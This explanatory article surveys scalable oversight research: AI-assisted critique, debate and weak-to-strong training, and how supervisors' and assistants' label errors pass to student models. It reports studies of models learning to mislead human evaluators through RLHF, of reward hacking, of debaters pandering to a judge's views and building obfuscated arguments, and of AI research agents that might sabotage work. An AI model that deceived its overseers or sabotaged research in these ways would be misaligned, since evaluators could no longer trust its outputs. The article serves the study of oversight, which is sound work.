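# AI-assisted supervisors and the errors their students inherit

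## How AI assistance enters the labels that train a model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding tools, learn first from a large body of text and then from judgments about particular outputs. A person or another model decides whether an answer is correct, or which of two replies is better, and developers store that judgment as a label and train on it. The supervisor is the person or model that makes the judgment, and the student is the model that learns from it. As models take on work that people find hard to check, researchers have begun to give the supervisor an AI assistant, which points out flaws in an answer, argues for it or explains it before the supervisor decides. Researchers call this and related methods scalable oversight.

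AI assistance can correct a supervisor's mistakes, but the assistant also makes mistakes. Because one model may advise on every item in a dataset, it can repeat the same mistake on similar items. Researchers therefore ask whether assistance reduces the errors in the labels or only replaces the supervisor's errors with the assistant's, and whether the student reproduces those errors.

### From a faulty program to a trained student

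*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, gives a small example. The task is to write a Python function that takes a file path and returns the file, but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution checks whether the text of the full path starts with "/safedir". The function correctly opens "/safedir/notes.txt" and refuses "/etc/passwd", but it also opens "/safedir_private/keys.txt", a file outside the directory whose path starts with the same eight characters. The check also misses symbolic links, which are entries inside the directory that point to files elsewhere.

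The assistant here was CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to critique code. Its comment describes the check as insecure, mentions links as well as similarly named directories, and recommends another Python function, commonpath, which compares paths directory by directory. A rater who reads the comment and tries a path like the one above will mark the program incorrect, while a rater who has no comment and tries two ordinary paths may well mark it correct.

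Comparing paths directory by directory, as the critique recommends, handles the similar names but does not follow links. If the next program in the queue uses only commonpath, a rater who has come to trust the critique could pass it, and the labels would then contain a mistake that the assistant encouraged.

The training set usually contains only the task, the program and a verdict, without the critique or the rater's reasons. A student has to learn from the programs alone what separates the accepted from the rejected.

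The simplest student is a classifier, which learns to label new programs "correct" or "incorrect". A reward model is similar but gives each answer a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method behind chatbots, people compare two or more answers to the same request, and developers train the reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then train a policy, a model that writes answers, to make high-scoring answers more likely. If raters keep passing programs with the faulty path check, the classifier will tend to pass them too, the reward model will score them about as highly as sound ones, and training will do little to make the policy write a safer check.

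AI assistants are often trained on human judgments too. For CriticGPT, contractors ranked its critiques, a reward model learned to predict the rankings, and OpenAI used that model to train CriticGPT. So the supervisors' preferences among critiques have already shaped the help they receive.

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI model replaces the human rater. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the subject, represents this by replacing the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ on request x, P_human(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x), with an AI model's probability, P_AI(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x). Some versions don't use stored labels or a separate reward model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ask an AI judge for eight independent verdicts on each solution and use the share of favourable ones as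 the policy's reward, so six favourable verdicts give a reward of 0.75.

### What each form of assistance puts before the supervisor

With a critique, the supervisor sees the task, the answer and a set of comments, each tied to a passage of the answer. OpenAI also tried a more intrusive setup, in which some contractors started their code reviews with CriticGPT's comments already filled in and could keep, edit or delete them. McAleese and colleagues report that contractors often deleted comments and less often added new ones, which suggests that a flaw CriticGPT missed could easily be left out of the final review.

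An explanation need not point out errors. For the file function, it might say that the code converts the path, compares it with the permitted directory and opens the file if they match. All of that is true, but it could make a rater more confident in a faulty program. With a suggested label, the assistant proposes only "correct" or "incorrect", perhaps with a degree of confidence, and the supervisor accepts or overrules it. A suggested label takes the least time to read and gives the supervisor the least to check.

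In consultancy and debate, AI models assist a supervisor by arguing for answers, and the supervisor acts as judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compare several versions on questions with two possible answers. In consultancy, one AI model argues for an answer and the judge can question it, but nobody argues the other side. The experimenters assign the model the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it would have chosen anyway, which is closer to how people use an AI adviser. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studies human judges in open consultancy, with and without further interventions.

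In debate with assigned sides, two models defend opposite answers and a judge reads the transcript. Debates in the 2024 experiments ran for three rounds by default. For the file function, one debater would have to argue that it is secure and the other that it is insecure, regardless of what either would have concluded alone. In open debate, one debater picks its side and the other must defend the opposite answer.

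*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) does not assign sides. A proposer writes a solution and defends it, and a critic states whether it agrees before arguing its case. The judge sees the problem, the solution and both sides' speeches. The change matters a good deal for systematic errors, because assigned sides guarantee an objection to the file function but also an equally determined objection to every sound program. A critic that is free to agree need not invent objections, but if it misses the same flaw as the proposer, the judge reads two endorsements of a faulty program.

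The formats also differ in what the judge can check. In some reading tasks, the debaters have an article that the judge never sees, so they help partly by quoting from it. With code, the judge has the whole program from the start but lacks the skill or patience to test it. An improvement in those reading tasks may come from better access to evidence, so it is a weaker test of whether argument helps a judge evaluate evidence it already has.

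### Why supervisors need help

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) explains the motive for AI assistance. People struggle to spot every bug in a codebase or every factual error in a long essay, so a model that learns from their judgments may learn to produce work that looks good to them but contains errors they consistently miss.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a human evaluator thinks it is correct, and the training reward, which only approximates the evaluator's judgment. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. The researchers then trained a policy to pass the two simplest tests available for each problem. After this training, evaluators accepted 47.9% of wrong programs, up from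 29.6%.

Those figures are in dispute. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that it cut off the end of roughly a third of the programming problems given to the policy. In a parallel reading experiment, the code withheld the story from the reward model and most of it from the policy. When they repaired one version of the reading experiment and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the apparent deception disappeared. They did not rerun the programming experiment or the human evaluations. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute the evidence on how much ordinary training leads models to do so.

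Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, because it teaches a policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. That seems right for occasional mistakes. But if a supervisor rejects every program that uses an unfamiliar but sound method, the policy will learn to avoid that method. A classifier trained on the supervisor's verdicts can copy either kind of mistake.

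### Random and systematic error

A label is wrong when it differs from the ground truth, which is the verdict an item deserves regardless of who judges it. Experimenters usually work on tasks where they can easily obtain the ground truth, for example by running a program against tests or comparing a mathematical answer with the known one. The result is only as reliable as the check, however. The faulty file function would pass a test set containing only "/safedir/notes.txt" and "/etc/passwd".

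Suppose two raters each mislabel 100 programs out of 1,000, so both are 90% accurate. One is tired and occasionally presses the wrong button, regardless of the kind of program. The other is careful but does not know that a path check can fail in the way described above, and all 100 errors fall on programs that contain one. The tired rater's errors are random, and since correct labels still outnumber wrong ones for every kind of program, a student with enough examples can learn the right rule. The careful rater's errors are systematic. They recur on a type of program that the student can recognise, and the labels consistently teach the wrong rule for it.

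Repeating a judgment reduces only random errors. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues base each reward on eight verdicts, which averages out a judge's inconsistency, but a judge that misses the same flaw every time will still give the faulty program full marks.

According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), human feedback is often described as "high-noise, low-bias", and AI feedback is the reverse. If so, AI assistance might replace scattered human errors with fewer but more systematic ones. This contrast is slightly oversimplified, because people who all rely on the same easy tests will also share a bias.

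### A small model in the supervisor's place

A strong student trained on a weaker supervisor's labels can become more accurate than the supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) named this effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The idea is that the strong model already has much of the relevant knowledge from its earlier training, and imperfect labels may be enough to draw it out.

Their experiment has three steps. They train a small model on ground truth and have it label fresh examples. They train a large model on those labels. For comparison, they also train the large model on ground truth, which gives a ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, places the student between the two:

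PGR = (student accuracy − weak accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − weak accuracy)

Suppose a small model judges 70% of programs correctly, a large student model trained on its labels reaches 79%, and the same large model trained on ground truth reaches 85%. The student has recovered 9 of the 15 points, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have with ground-truth labels.

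PGR is harder to interpret when an assistant helps the supervisor. If critiques raise the supervisor's accuracy in this example from 70% to 78%, and the new student reaches 82%, the student is better than before. But its PGR falls to 4/7, or about 0.57, because PGR is measured from the supervisor's accuracy, which has risen. PGR also doesn't show which errors remain. The 18% that this student gets wrong might be scattered, or might include every program with a faulty path check.

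The share of the gap recovered also varies widely between tasks. Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half of it on language benchmarks when a model of roughly GPT-2's level supervised GPT-4, but only around a tenth when the student was a reward model for ChatGPT. More recently, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested four known methods, including one that trains the strong model to write critiques for its weak teacher. After a week of tuning on chat preferences, their best result was 0.23. A team of AI agents then found methods that reached 0.97 in five days. One of the agents' leading methods gave no clear gain on a production model.

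Small models make convenient supervisors because they are cheap and quick, and an experimenter can vary their ability. The 2024 comparison of debate and consultancy took about five million model calls, far more than any panel of human judges could have answered. But small models are an imperfect substitute for people. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so they may copy human errors more easily than today's models copy a small model's errors. The students in their experiments may also have seen human-level solutions in their original training text, which would make good performance easier to draw out than it will be on problems no person has solved.

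Human and AI supervisors also differ when they have to read an argument and decide how far to trust it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while most of the weaker AI judges had no comparable gain. Some of the difference may come from where the judges started, since two of the AI judges were already right about 85% of the time and had less room to improve. Still, it is a reason not to assume that results with AI judges will hold for people, or vice versa.

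This raises two questions that need different experiments. The first is which errors assistance removes from the labels, which it leaves, and which it adds. The second is what a student learns from the resulting labels. Counting correct labels cannot answer the second question because, as Li and Cai (2026) argue in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, a supervisor's value to a student depends on which of its errors the student inherits.

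## When assistance should remove errors, and the case that it only replaces them

With two possible labels, such as "correct" and "incorrect", simple arithmetic shows which errors an assistant can remove and which it can add. Suppose the supervisor and the assistant each judge every item alone, and the supervisor then reads the assistant's advice and gives a final verdict. When the two already agree, the advice gives the supervisor no reason to change the label, so an item that both get wrong stays wrong. Only disagreements matter. Let c be the rate at which the supervisor follows the assistant in a disagreement when the assistant is right, and d the rate at which the supervisor follows it when it is wrong. Then:

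new error = old error − c × P(supervisor wrong, assistant right) + d × P(supervisor right, assistant wrong)

P is the share of all items. The c term counts mistakes that assistance corrects, and the d term counts errors that it introduces, which are wrong labels on items the supervisor would have got right alone.

### An example with 1,000 programs

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 programs, a supervisor mislabels 200 and an assistant mislabels 100, including 40 that the supervisor also gets wrong. The supervisor usually recognises good advice (c = 0.9) but accepts half of the bad advice (d = 0.5).

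| Who gets the program wrong alone | Programs | Wrong labels without assistance | Wrong labels with assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Supervisor only | 160 | 160 | 16 |
| Assistant only | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Neither | 740 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 86 |

The supervisor corrects 144 mistakes and picks up 30 new ones from the assistant, so the total falls from 200 to 86, fewer than the supervisor or the assistant makes alone. But the proportion of the supervisor's errors that the assistant also makes rises from 20% (40 of 200) to 81% (70 of 86).

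If the supervisor always defers (c = d = 1), the final labels are the assistant's labels, with the same 100 errors. Assistance then only replaces the supervisor's errors with the assistant's, but the labels still improve because this assistant is more accurate than the supervisor. A supervisor who follows half of all advice without being able to tell good from bad (c = d = 0.5) ends up with 150 errors, midway between the two. To beat the assistant, the supervisor needs some ability to tell good advice from bad. With c at 0.9, the supervisor in the example beats the assistant as long as d stays below about 0.73.

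The overlap between the supervisor's and the assistant's mistakes also matters. If they shared 90 errors instead of 40, with the same accuracies and the same c and d, the assisted labels would contain 106 errors, slightly more than the assistant makes alone. Even a supervisor who always knew when to take the assistant's advice would still make the 90 shared errors. Researchers therefore measure how often models make the same mistakes, as well as how accurate each one is.

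Both rates in the formula are averages, so they can hide differences between topics. A supervisor might reject nearly all bad advice about arithmetic while accepting all bad advice about file paths. The formula also ignores cases where an assistant reaches the right verdict but explains it so badly that the supervisor abandons a correct answer.

A more serious limitation is that it counts errors in the labels, not in the student. Suppose 120 of the 1,000 programs contain the faulty path check from the file function. Suppose also that all 100 of the assistant's errors consist of passing such programs, and that the supervisor's other 160 errors fall at random on the remaining 880. The supervisor labels 40 of the 120 faulty programs "correct" without assistance and 70 with it, so most of the labels for this type are right without assistance and wrong with it.

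Suppose an idealised student learns the majority verdict for each type of program. If it trains on the unassisted labels, it ignores the scattered errors, rejects all 120 faulty programs and gets everything right. If it trains on the assisted labels, it passes all 120 and its accuracy falls to 88%, even though label accuracy has risen from 80% to 91.4%. The majority verdict on these programs flips once d exceeds one third. No real student follows majorities so strictly, but the example shows that more accurate labels can produce a less accurate student.

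### The inherited-error argument

The case that assistance only replaces errors rests on three premises:

- The supervisor cannot check the assistant independently.
- The assistant errs systematically.
- The student can predict the assistant's errors from the items it trains on.

If all three hold, the argument goes, the assistant's errors pass into the labels and the student learns them.

The premise about checking is a claim about c and d. A supervisor with no independent way to check cannot tell good advice from bad, and so follows both equally often. But checking an objection is often much easier than finding it. A rater who would never have thought of trying "/safedir_private/keys.txt" can run the program on that path within seconds of reading a critique that mentions it. If the program refuses the path, the rater learns that the critique was mistaken.

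Supervisors should find it easier to catch an assistant's false alarms than the flaws it misses, because when a critique reports no flaws, they have nothing specific to test.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a stricter way for a person to use a model's answers. The person accepts a claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on how often it lets a false claim through. If three independent checks each pass a false claim at most 20% of the time, all three will pass it at most 0.8% of the time. The model's answers can influence which question the person asks next, so the limits have to hold whatever the earlier conversation contained.

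*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives mathematical protocols for checking a single AI model with no opponent. One of them applies to computations that still give the right result when some intermediate answers are wrong. The checker can be too weak to carry out the computation but must have a description of it. The paper leaves open how to handle tasks that people don't know how to perform at all, which are the tasks where supervisors most need help.

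Training can also make an assistant harder to check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates the mistakes of AI agents used in safety research among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Something similar could happen to an assistant such as CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained on raters' preferences. Its error rate would fall while d rose, because the remaining mistakes would be the ones raters accept.

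The premise about systematic error is easier to defend. Asking a model the same question several times removes many of its random errors but leaves the mistakes it makes nearly every time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* adds that shared weights, data and training may make AI outputs more correlated than the work of different people.

It also predicts that AI mistakes will look unlike human ones. Assistance could then remove more errors, because the assistant and the supervisor would share fewer of them, but supervisors may find the unfamiliar mistakes harder to recognise.

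The assistant's errors may be predictable to the student, which sees the same program the assistant saw and so can in principle learn which programs the assistant tends to get wrong. But the pattern may be too intricate to learn, or may depend on how the assistant happened to word its advice, which the student never sees. Experiments are needed to find out which patterns students learn.

The conclusion does not follow from the three premises alone. In the example, the student copied the assistant's mistake only because wrong labels outnumbered right ones for that type of program. A supervisor who catches most of the bad advice can keep right labels in the majority, and a strong student may already know enough to resist some wrong labels. So the argument is sound for a supervisor who defers completely, but weakens as the supervisor gets better at rejecting bad advice.

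### Rewarding an opponent for finding the flaw

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to help a judge who cannot check a strong AI model directly. Its two debaters are equally strong and one's win is the other's loss, so when one makes a false claim, the other gains by exposing it. The judge's verdict is the training reward, so the debaters are the students.

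Their central hypothesis is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They illustrate it with a problem about counting primes. Suppose a debater called Alice gives the wrong number of primes below a million, and the judge can test whether a single number is prime but can't count them all. Alice has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range. If the two figures add up to her wrong total, at least one of them must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. She then splits that half again. After about twenty rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge tests it. The judge has checked only a tiny part of the calculation, but Bob's choices have ensured that Alice is wrong about that part.

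The general result uses complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they take to solve. Let H(q) be the verdict of a judge whose time on a question q can grow only as a polynomial in the question's length. If the judge answers alone, the solvable problems are those in P. If one model supplies a solution x and the judge checks it, the solvable problems are those in NP, where some x makes H(q, x) true. If an opponent can reply with y, the first model wins only if some x makes H(q, x, y) true for every y. Each further round adds another "for some" or "for every". When the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory and no limit on time. Researchers believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

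Irving and colleagues call this an analogy. It requires debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly, and a judge who applies the rule H without mistakes. They also ran a small experiment in which an image classifier judged handwritten digits from only six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when the debaters chose the pixels. The debaters helped by selecting evidence, and nobody had to follow an argument.

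If the hypothesis holds, an opponent should make a judge less likely to accept a wrong answer. It should help especially with omissions, which a single critic cannot reveal, because the opponent is rewarded for finding what the other model left out.

The details of the reward matter, however. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters who have to learn what the judge will accept. They show that scoring an opponent by how many debates it loses in the worst case gives it no incentive to choose one strategy over another. Some arguments are irrefutable, so in the worst case even the best opponent loses every debate.

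In one of their constructed problems, this lets a false answer survive indefinitely. With a one in four chance, Alice starts with a false answer and a weak argument, and Bob's replies happen to support her. She then keeps winning and never tries the true answer. This doesn't happen if the score counts only the losses Bob could have avoided, and Alice then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. Even that scoring fails in another of their problems, where opposing debaters can get half the questions wrong, while debaters who cooperate to learn the truth get at most one wrong.

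### When both debaters believe the same falsehood

An opponent can expose a false claim only if it knows or suspects that the claim is false. If both debaters believe that the faulty path check is safe, a critic that is free to agree will do so. If sides are assigned, one debater has to object without knowing the real objection, so the judge hears a weak case for the right verdict while the other debater argues sincerely for the wrong one.

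The theoretical analysis in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) attributes the gain from debate to cases where two models disagree and one of them is right. It assumes that a model argues more persuasively for the correct answer, so the judge can side with whichever debater has it. Suppose two debaters each get 100 of 1,000 items wrong and share 60 of those errors. A judge who relies entirely on them and settles every disagreement correctly will avoid the errors that only one debater made, but will still get the 60 shared items wrong.

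The assumption about persuasiveness may not hold in these cases either. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their prior beliefs. This helps the judge when those beliefs are true, but when both debaters believe the same falsehood, the one defending it has the advantage.

The models in that study also tended to choose positions that suited the judge's described character over positions the models believed. Debaters that pick their own side this way could reinforce a judge's mistake even if they don't share it.

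### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debate can also fail when both debaters know that a conclusion is false. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, partly on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody can find its factors in a practical amount of time. Quick tests can show that a number has factors without finding them, so both debaters know that RSA-2048 has some. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits the claim into two parts: there are no prime factors below some number X, and there are none above it. At least one part must be false, but to say which, the honest debater would need to know where a factor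 lies, and repeating that choice would eventually produce the factor itself. Bob can therefore only guess which part is wrong, whereas he could always identify it in the prime-counting debate.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble in practice, because a judge could see that factoring is much harder than running a test. They found the physics arguments harder to dismiss. To build one, a debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for the claim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support nearly anything.

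The judge cannot easily recognise such a dishonest argument by its form. An honest argument can also be long and depend on every step, and its opponent can also say that there is probably a mistake somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is right, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can reliably support an argument only if a random search would find its flaws, because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to overturn it.

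### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) addressed part of this problem with a protocol in which the debater arguing for the correct answer can expect the higher reward even with limited computing power. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form people could judge, which for a large program means documentation detailed enough to answer every plausible objection.

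*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the shorter format but changes the opponent's task. A prover, Alice, answers a question and breaks her argument into smaller claims. An estimator, Bob, gives probabilities for the claims and doesn't have to say which one is false. Alice picks a claim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She then breaks that claim down, and Bob gives new probabilities. Alice earns a reward when she correctly predicts how Bob's new estimates will differ from his old one. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's estimate.

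Alice gains very little by hiding a flaw she can't find herself. Suppose she divides a false conclusion into ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. The claim Alice picks will probably be true, in which case Bob's estimate will be wrong by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, his error will shrink to about 0.01.

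The proof assumes that human judgment in the last round is correct. It also assumes that an honest prover has a strategy that answers every smaller claim correctly, an assumption Brown-Cohen and colleagues call provability. Finally, the argument must be stable, meaning that if each claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number.

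Their example of a stable argument is a claim that most published studies support a drug. If two thirds of the studies support it, a quarter of those would have to be mistaken before the majority changed, so ρ is 4. A mathematical proof with 100 steps is much less stable because one wrong step ruins it, so ρ is 100.

Under these assumptions, an honest prover can secure a minimum reward against any estimator. For any prover strategy, some estimator also keeps the prover's average reward close to what its rate of correct answers would earn. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but only by a limited factor. So if training reaches the right equilibrium, the prover will answer all but a small share of questions correctly. The protocol rejects Alice's argument if it is unstable, even when it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling mathematical claims separately,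 with proofs that a computer can check.

The bound on the estimator's size is less reassuring in practice, because one term grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims at each step. With two claims this term is 64, and with ten it is about a billion. The proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. Constructing it the way the proof does requires the true answers, so nobody could do it, and developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds an estimator as good. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem's definition of stability.

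*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims and says which of them are true. If Bob shows that the argument is too fragile, she loses. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of papers support a conclusion when most do not. A random pick from the papers she lists as supporting it then has at least a one in four chance of finding a false example.

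The debate continues on the chosen claim, and a person judges the final claim. With five levels and a ρ of 4, a single debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false answer, so the debaters have to repeat it several thousand times to be confident of catching one. Checking everything would take about 9.5 billion judgments if each claim splits into 99 smaller ones. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better than debate if it can only put questions to the human judge and uses no information about how the judge reaches an answer.

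This protocol partly addresses the problem of shared false beliefs. Bob picks claims at random, so even if he shares all of Alice's mistakes, he will sometimes send a false claim to the human judge, who then has to recognise it as false.

Everyone must also agree on how the smaller claims support the larger one. If fifty papers all rely on the same faulty dataset, counting them as fifty independent pieces of evidence gives the wrong answer even when the judge assesses each paper correctly by ordinary standards. The forum version of *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* lists such correlated evidence as an unsolved problem for debate.

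### When the judge errs systematically

Both protocols treat the human judge's final answer as the truth. If judges consistently accept the faulty path check, a debate can identify the crucial line of code and still end with the wrong verdict.

Irving and colleagues raised a version of this worry in 2018. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. A debate follows only one line of argument, so one debater may rely on a premise that both debaters accept and neither defends, even though the judge thinks it is false. Their suggested remedies included taking a majority vote of several judges, training judges, and identifying questions that people judge badly. A majority vote doesn't correct a bias that most judges share. But people sometimes change their wrong beliefs. The human judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues started out wrong more often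 than right and still improved after reading a debate.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. They expect random judging errors to cancel out during training, so they focus on systematic ones.

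To limit these errors, the developer would need human judges who don't stray too far from the truth. The AI model that stands in for them during most of training must also match their judgments closely enough, because it can add its own errors to labels that people never see.

Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring the human errors with trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where experimenters know the right answers. The results might not apply to questions without known answers, and nobody yet knows how few errors would be acceptable. They expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to establish, and they don't think the case is strong with current techniques.

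*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post from Irving's team at the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a debate that tolerates some systematic errors in unknown places. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, may then change the human's answers however he likes on any set of questions up to that fraction. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives any errors within that limit. An argument that depends on one human verdict fails because Bob can change that verdict, so Alice has a better chance with an argument supported by many different verdicts.

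The difficulty is specifying which questions the fraction covers. Suppose people misjudge 1% of the programming questions they normally see, and every question they misjudge is about file paths. If trained debaters learn to steer every dispute towards file paths, people could be wrong about almost every question they are asked. The 1% figure would still be correct for ordinary questions, but it would no longer be a reason to trust the debate. Researchers could avoid this by measuring errors on the questions that debates produce, but they would then have to show that people answer those unusual questions reliably.

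A commenter on the post further objected that, for almost any single question, the relevant human answers make up a tiny fraction of all possible answers. If Bob chooses his set after seeing the question, he could rewrite all of the relevant ones, and Alice would lose even when she is right. The commenter also asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the true answers. A respondent suggested comparing ordinary judgments with those of larger, more expert teams, or raising ε until the debate stops being useful and then lowering it a little. The respondent admitted that the second method isn't ideal, and it sets the safety margin by what the system can tolerate, regardless of the real error rate.

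Most of this theory is about whether the right debater wins, and little of it covers what the debaters learn from a judge who is sometimes wrong. Lechner and colleagues study what the debaters learn. In their model, the debaters face a series of yes-or-no questions and see only the judge's verdict on each debate, never the true answers. They measure a problem's difficulty by m, the number of mistakes that the best non-random strategy may make when the judge is always right and the debaters cooperate.

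When a student sees labels directly, k wrong labels need not cause many more than k mistakes over a long run, so the student's error rate can approach the error rate of the labels. When the student learns from debate, wrong verdicts can cause many more mistakes. For any m, Lechner and colleagues construct problems in which k wrong verdicts cause every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to k × m. In a simpler example, if the judge is always right, cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they train. If the judge gives an average of k wrong verdicts, every strategy leads to at least 1.5k mistakes on average.

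These are worst cases in artificial problems, so they don't predict how a real language model would behave. But they undermine the assumption that a student will make errors no more often than its judge. A wrong verdict in a debate can mislead the student about what counts as a good argument, and the student may then apply that lesson to questions the judge would have decided correctly.

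## Which label errors a student copies

A student that learns directly from labels, without a debate, can make fewer errors than the labels contain. Which errors disappear depends largely on whether they are simulatable, meaning that the student can predict the wrong label from the item alone. The idea comes from small experiments in an appendix to the 2023 weak-to-strong paper by Burns and colleagues.

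### Predictable errors and random ones

The first experiments used SciQ, a set of science questions, each with a proposed answer to mark correct or incorrect. A model from the GPT-4 family turned each item into a long list of numbers called features. The researchers left that model unchanged and trained only linear probes, which are simple classifiers that give each feature a weight and add up the results. The weak supervisor was a probe that used only the first k features. The student was a probe that used more features, so it could reproduce its supervisor exactly by giving the extra ones a weight of zero.

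The supervisors learned from 10,000 items with correct labels and then labelled another 13,000 for the students. The students were barely more accurate than their supervisors. On new items, a student agreed with its supervisor far more often than the supervisor was right, so it must have copied many of the supervisor's errors.

Burns and colleagues then took the correct labels and flipped some at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisors' labels. This time the students became much more accurate than their labels. A probe applies the same weights to every item, and no set of weights can predict random flips on items it wasn't trained on.

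A third experiment mixed the two kinds of error. The researchers took the labels of a supervisor with 300 features and randomly flipped varying numbers of them. A student with all the features averaged out the flips but kept the supervisor's own mistakes, so it ended up about as accurate as the supervisor.

They also compared six sets of labels with the same accuracy on a range of language tasks. One set came from a small model. For the others, they started from the correct labels and flipped some of them:

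- at random
- on the longest items
- on the shortest items
- where a strong model trained on correct labels was least confident
- where that strong model was right and most confident

The share of the performance gap that students recovered varied widely among the six. Students trained on labels with random flips often kept improving throughout training, while those trained on the small model's labels often improved at first and then began to copy its errors. Copying began much sooner when the errors all fell on the longest items.

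### How much students copy from a small model

In the main experiments, where small language models did the labelling, students copied only some of the errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every training item once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on chat preferences and 15 on language benchmarks. Nobody could do this in practice, because finding that moment requires the correct answers.

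Larger students agreed with fewer of their supervisors' errors, although they had more capacity to imitate them. Burns and colleagues suggest that the mistakes of small models may be hard for large ones to fit, at least with limited data. When there are only two labels, a student that disagrees with a wrong label is right, so the larger students were more accurate on the items their supervisors got wrong. A simpler possible explanation is that they could already answer more of those items correctly before training began.

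The researchers reduced copying by adding what they call a confidence loss. Training normally rewards a student only for matching the labels. The confidence loss also rewards it for being confident in its own predictions, even when the labels disagree. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. The confidence loss slightly hurt smaller students, presumably because their own predictions were less reliable.

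A student that copies errors may still represent the right answers internally. On a subset of the language tasks, a probe trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy using the original strong model's features. After the researchers fine-tuned the strong model on weak labels, a new probe trained on correct labels reached 78%, compared with 82% from fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels. Training on the flawed labels had made the right answers easier to extract, though the student's own answers were less accurate than the new probe's.

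Future models may be able to imitate people much more easily, so Burns and colleagues also tested an extreme case. They gave each item an extra sentence that stated the weak supervisor's verdict and asked for the student's own, so the student could copy the supervisor just by reading. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, or from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. A student that saw an assistant's critique next to each program might be able to copy it just as easily.

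### Why some systematic errors disappear

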